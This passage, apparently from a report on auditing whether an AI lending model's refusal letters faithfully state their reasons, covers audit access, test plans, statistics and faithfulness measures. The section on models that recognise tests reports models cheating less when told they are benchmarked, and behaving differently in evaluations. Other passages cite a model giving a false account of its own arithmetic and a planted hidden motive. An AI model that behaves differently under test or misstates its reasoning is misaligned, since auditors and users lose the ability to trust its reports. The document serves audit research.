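|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether changing a fact changes the decision, and whether the new letter mentions that fact | Whether customers get the same model as the auditor, and whether past letters were faithful |
| Raw reasoning and logs | Whether a real refusal can be reproduced and then reversed, and whether the reasoning mentioned a fact that the letter left out | Whether the reasoning itself leaves something out |
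| Weights | Whether the activations contain a consideration missing from the text, and whether changing them changes the decision | How the model combined all the facts |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats access to outputs as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence about the actual system and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since output access can be necessary without being sufficient. Outputs can be enough to refute the lender's claim. If the model refuses an application but approves the same application with a longer stay at the address, and the letter never mentions the address, the auditor can tell without the weights that the letter left something out. Weights are more useful for searching for influences that nobody thought to test.

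Auditors of the largest models often work at the middle level. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR (2026) ten business days of access with visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR was assessing the model's ability to do AI research, not its explanations. It relied mainly on the company's information and ran a few tests of its own.

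Raw reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ranks the model among the most capable it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. The company takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Fixing the test in advance

The lender in this example has complete logs and can still run the model version that made the decisions. The auditor writes down the following plan before running anything.

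1. Draw 300 refusals at random from the last three months. The lender doesn't choose them.
2. Rerun each original application ten times.
3. Change the time at the address to five years, correct anything else in the file that would contradict this, and run the edited application ten times.
4. Count a reversal if the model refuses the original at least nine times and approves the edited version at least nine times.
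5. Have two people who haven't seen the reruns mark whether the letter that the lender actually sent mentions the address.
6. Publish the result, whatever it is.

The fourth step reduces the risk of mistaking a chance change in decisions for a reversal. That risk is highest when the model refuses an application half the time whatever the address. Nine or more refusals in one set of ten runs then have a probability of 11/1,024, as do nine or more approvals in the other set, so the chance of a false reversal is about 1 in 8,700. However, the rule misses moderate effects. In the earlier invented example, a longer stay reduced the applicant's refusals from 97 in 100 to 57 in 100, a change that would almost never count as a reversal.

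Writing the plan down also prevents the auditor from trying many facts and reporting only the one that looks worst. If an auditor tests 20 harmless facts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A fixed plan also stops the lender from choosing a flattering judge or measure afterwards.

### How many decisions the audit needs

Suppose that the longer stay reverses 20 of the 300 refusals, and that 5 of those 20 letters mention the address. The best estimate of the mention rate is 25%, but 20 is a small sample. A common formula for the 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

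$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *p̂* is the observed rate of 0.25, *n* is 20 and *z* is 1.96. The result runs from 11% to 47%. If many auditors drew samples like this one, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

Even the top of this interval is far below the promised 95%, so 20 reversals are enough to refute the claim, but not to show whether the letters mention the address an eighth of the time or nearly half. Narrowing the estimate to within 10 percentage points would take about 72 reversals, which at this rate means rerunning 1,080 refusals. Narrowing it to within 5 points would take about 288 reversals, or 4,320 refusals.

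The lender could also present the same results much more favorably. Fifteen letters failed to mention the address when it was decisive. That is 75% of the letters for which the address was decisive but only 5% of all 300, so the lender could truthfully say that the audit found no such omission in 95% of its letters. The agreed claim prevents this by specifying which letters the percentage must be based on.

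A clean result has limits too. If the auditor finds no undisclosed influence in 300 independent trials, the largest true rate *p* that remains compatible with this at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

which gives a *p* of about 1%. A lender that refuses 2,000 people a week could still be sending about 20 misleading letters a week. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a single omission. The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 were ten near-copies of each of 30 applications, and copies always gave the same result, the auditor would really have 30 trials and the limit would be 9.5%.

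Confirming the lender's 95% claim takes more work than refuting it. The auditor would need 59 reversals if every letter mentioned the address, or 93 if one letter omitted it. At 20 reversals per 300 refusals, that means rerunning 885 or 1,395 applications. Even a perfect score would cover only the address, and the postcode and the branch manager's notes would each need a separate test.

### Trying the audit on a model with a known reason

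The auditor also needs to know how often the audit is wrong. One way to measure this is to run it on a model whose reasons are known because they were deliberately built in. Zhou and colleagues did this with altered bird photographs, and Plunkett and colleagues did it with models trained to give chosen weights to the features of loans and apartments. For the lender, the auditor could train one copy of the model to refuse people with short stays at their address but give missed payments as the reason, and another to refuse the same people and give the address as the reason.

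The audit should flag the first copy's letters and clear the second's. If it catches a share *c* of the false letters and wrongly flags a share *f* of the honest ones, the auditor can correct the observed rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{c - f}$$

Suppose *c* is 90% and, as in the audit above, 5% of all letters are flagged. The corrected rate is 4.5% if *f* is 1%, but only 1.2% if *f* is 4%, in which case most of the flagged letters are false alarms. Measuring *f* also requires a decent sample, because even with no false alarms among 100 honest letters, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

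A planted behavior may be easier to catch than one a model picked up in ordinary training, because the person who planted it usually makes it simple and strong, and the auditor knows where to look. If a test misses a planted behavior, that is therefore a good reason to reject the test, but finding one shows only that the test can work. When Anthropic hid a motive in Claude Haiku 3.5, an automated auditor with an autoencoder still missed it in more than 80% of attempts.

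Researchers have also compared measures of faithfulness using cases where the model's reasons are known. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava edited facts inside language models, then paired an explanation that fitted the model's altered knowledge with one that did not. A good measure should give the first a higher score. The tests covered fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and questions that need several steps. The measure that replaces the model's reasoning with filler did best overall, but results varied with the task and the model. Graded scores generally did better than yes-or-no verdicts, although noise could affect them. The method depends on the edit having worked, because otherwise the explanation treated as faithful is also false.

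Different measures agree only partly. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, training on one text-altering test improved results on another about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half that chance alone might produce. This doesn't show whether two tests identify the same bad explanations. In Zaman and Srivastava's other experiments, many texts failed the hint test but passed the filler or unlearning tests, which suggests that tests often disagree about which explanations are bad. The lender's auditor should therefore choose the test that matches the claim rather than average several.

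### Faithful or merely consistent

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that most of these tests don't measure faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with its other outputs, so they can show only that its answers and explanations are consistent with each other. A consistent model could still reach its answers by a process that its explanations don't describe.

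A test that looked only at outputs would not catch Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59. The model described the school method, which gives the right answer for any two numbers, and the model usually gets small sums right, so its answers would usually match that method's.

Parcalabescu and Frank compared existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, and added their own measure, CC-SHAP. It uses Shapley values to score how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of scores. If the address contributed heavily to "declined" but hardly at all to the letter, the score would be low. They describe this too as a measure of self-consistency. CC-SHAP also has the weaknesses of Shapley values, including their dependence on a baseline.

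Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept the connection and make consistency the goal. They treat a self-description as faithful if it matches what the model does on other inputs, and point out that training can close a gap by changing either the description or the behaviour. The lender could therefore either write letters that mention the address or train the model to stop using it. Retraining might be better for applicants, but it would not make the letters already sent more faithful.

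The objection matters most for a company that claims to understand how its model decides, because a consistent explanation can describe the wrong mechanism. It matters much less for the audit of the letters. Changing the address and rerunning the application tests whether the address affects the decision, even though the auditor sees only outputs. The agreed claim is about that effect, so the applicant doesn't need to know how the model's layers produced the decision.

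### Why readers can't do the checking

The lender might propose a cheaper audit, in which loan officers say whether the explanations help them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people who work with an AI system about as accurate as they are. On three sets of tasks, people and the system did better together than either did alone, but adding explanations did not improve the results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

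Si and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with language models, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Eighty people checked factual claims using either a search engine or a model's explanations. Those who read explanations were faster than those who used search and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. Showing them arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance but did not make them significantly more accurate than people using search.

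An average can hide the problem, as these invented results for the lender's officers show.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions that officers accept | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong decisions that officers accept | 40% | 50% |
| Officers' overall accuracy, if 90% of the model's decisions are correct | 78% | 86% |

Overall accuracy rises by eight points, but the officers are no better at telling good decisions from bad ones. They accept ten points more of both, which raises accuracy because most decisions are correct. To test whether explanations help officers catch mistakes, an auditor has to include enough wrong decisions and report the results for those separately. Sun treats this usefulness to the reader as distinct from plausibility and faithfulness, and a good result on it would not show that the letters are true.

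### Models that recognise a test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that one advantage of querying a system directly is that the results are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. That guarantee fails if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 recognized when it was being tested. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed transcripts of the company's automated tests, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the system card that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

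cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either size or direction. The objection is a good one, because a model might behave better when it suspects a test, or might take more risks because it thinks nothing is at stake. There is doubt about the percentages as well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out before Mythos 5.2, lists among its limitations that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

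In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating, then measured the effect of adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

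| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An auditor who had announced the test would have seen about a fifth of the newer model's cheating. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction for OpenAI's models. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for substantially improved their results, and giving them a false purpose made the results substantially worse. This may help explain the result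 for Fable 5.2, since peralice's line also indicated what the benchmark measured.

The effect of test awareness also differs between models. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes finding activations associated with test awareness in open-weight models and steering the models towards or away from it. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* describes the same method and reports significant effects on safety behaviour that varied from model to model. An auditor therefore can't correct test results by a standard amount.

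The lender's audit is less exposed than most to the risk that the model behaves differently when tested, because it grades letters the model wrote in ordinary use, before anyone had planned an audit. Rerunning an unedited application gives the model the same text it received the first time. An edited application might look like a test, for example if it lists a 19-year-old as having owned a home for five years. To check whether this matters, the auditor can rerun the edited batch with an added notice that a regulator is testing how the lender uses addresses. If the number of reversals falls from 20 to 8, the model's decisions depend on cues about the test's purpose, and the original count of 20 is hard to trust.

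### Reporting the result

Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditors' access and methods. The lender's auditor should therefore publish the agreed claim, the model version, the plan and any departures from it, both the 20 reversals and the 300 refusals, the interval, and the results from the rigged copies.

Readers also need to know who controlled the text of an audit report. METR (2026) opens its summary on Mythos 5.2 by stating that it worked under an unpaid agreement, that Anthropic could review and edit its draft, and that METR approved the final version. Such a note helps readers judge how independent an audit was, although it doesn't make the audit independent.

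The auditor tested one fact in one version of the model, and the finding applies only to that fact and that version. If the supplier replaces the model, the lender has no evidence about the new model's letters until someone repeats the test.
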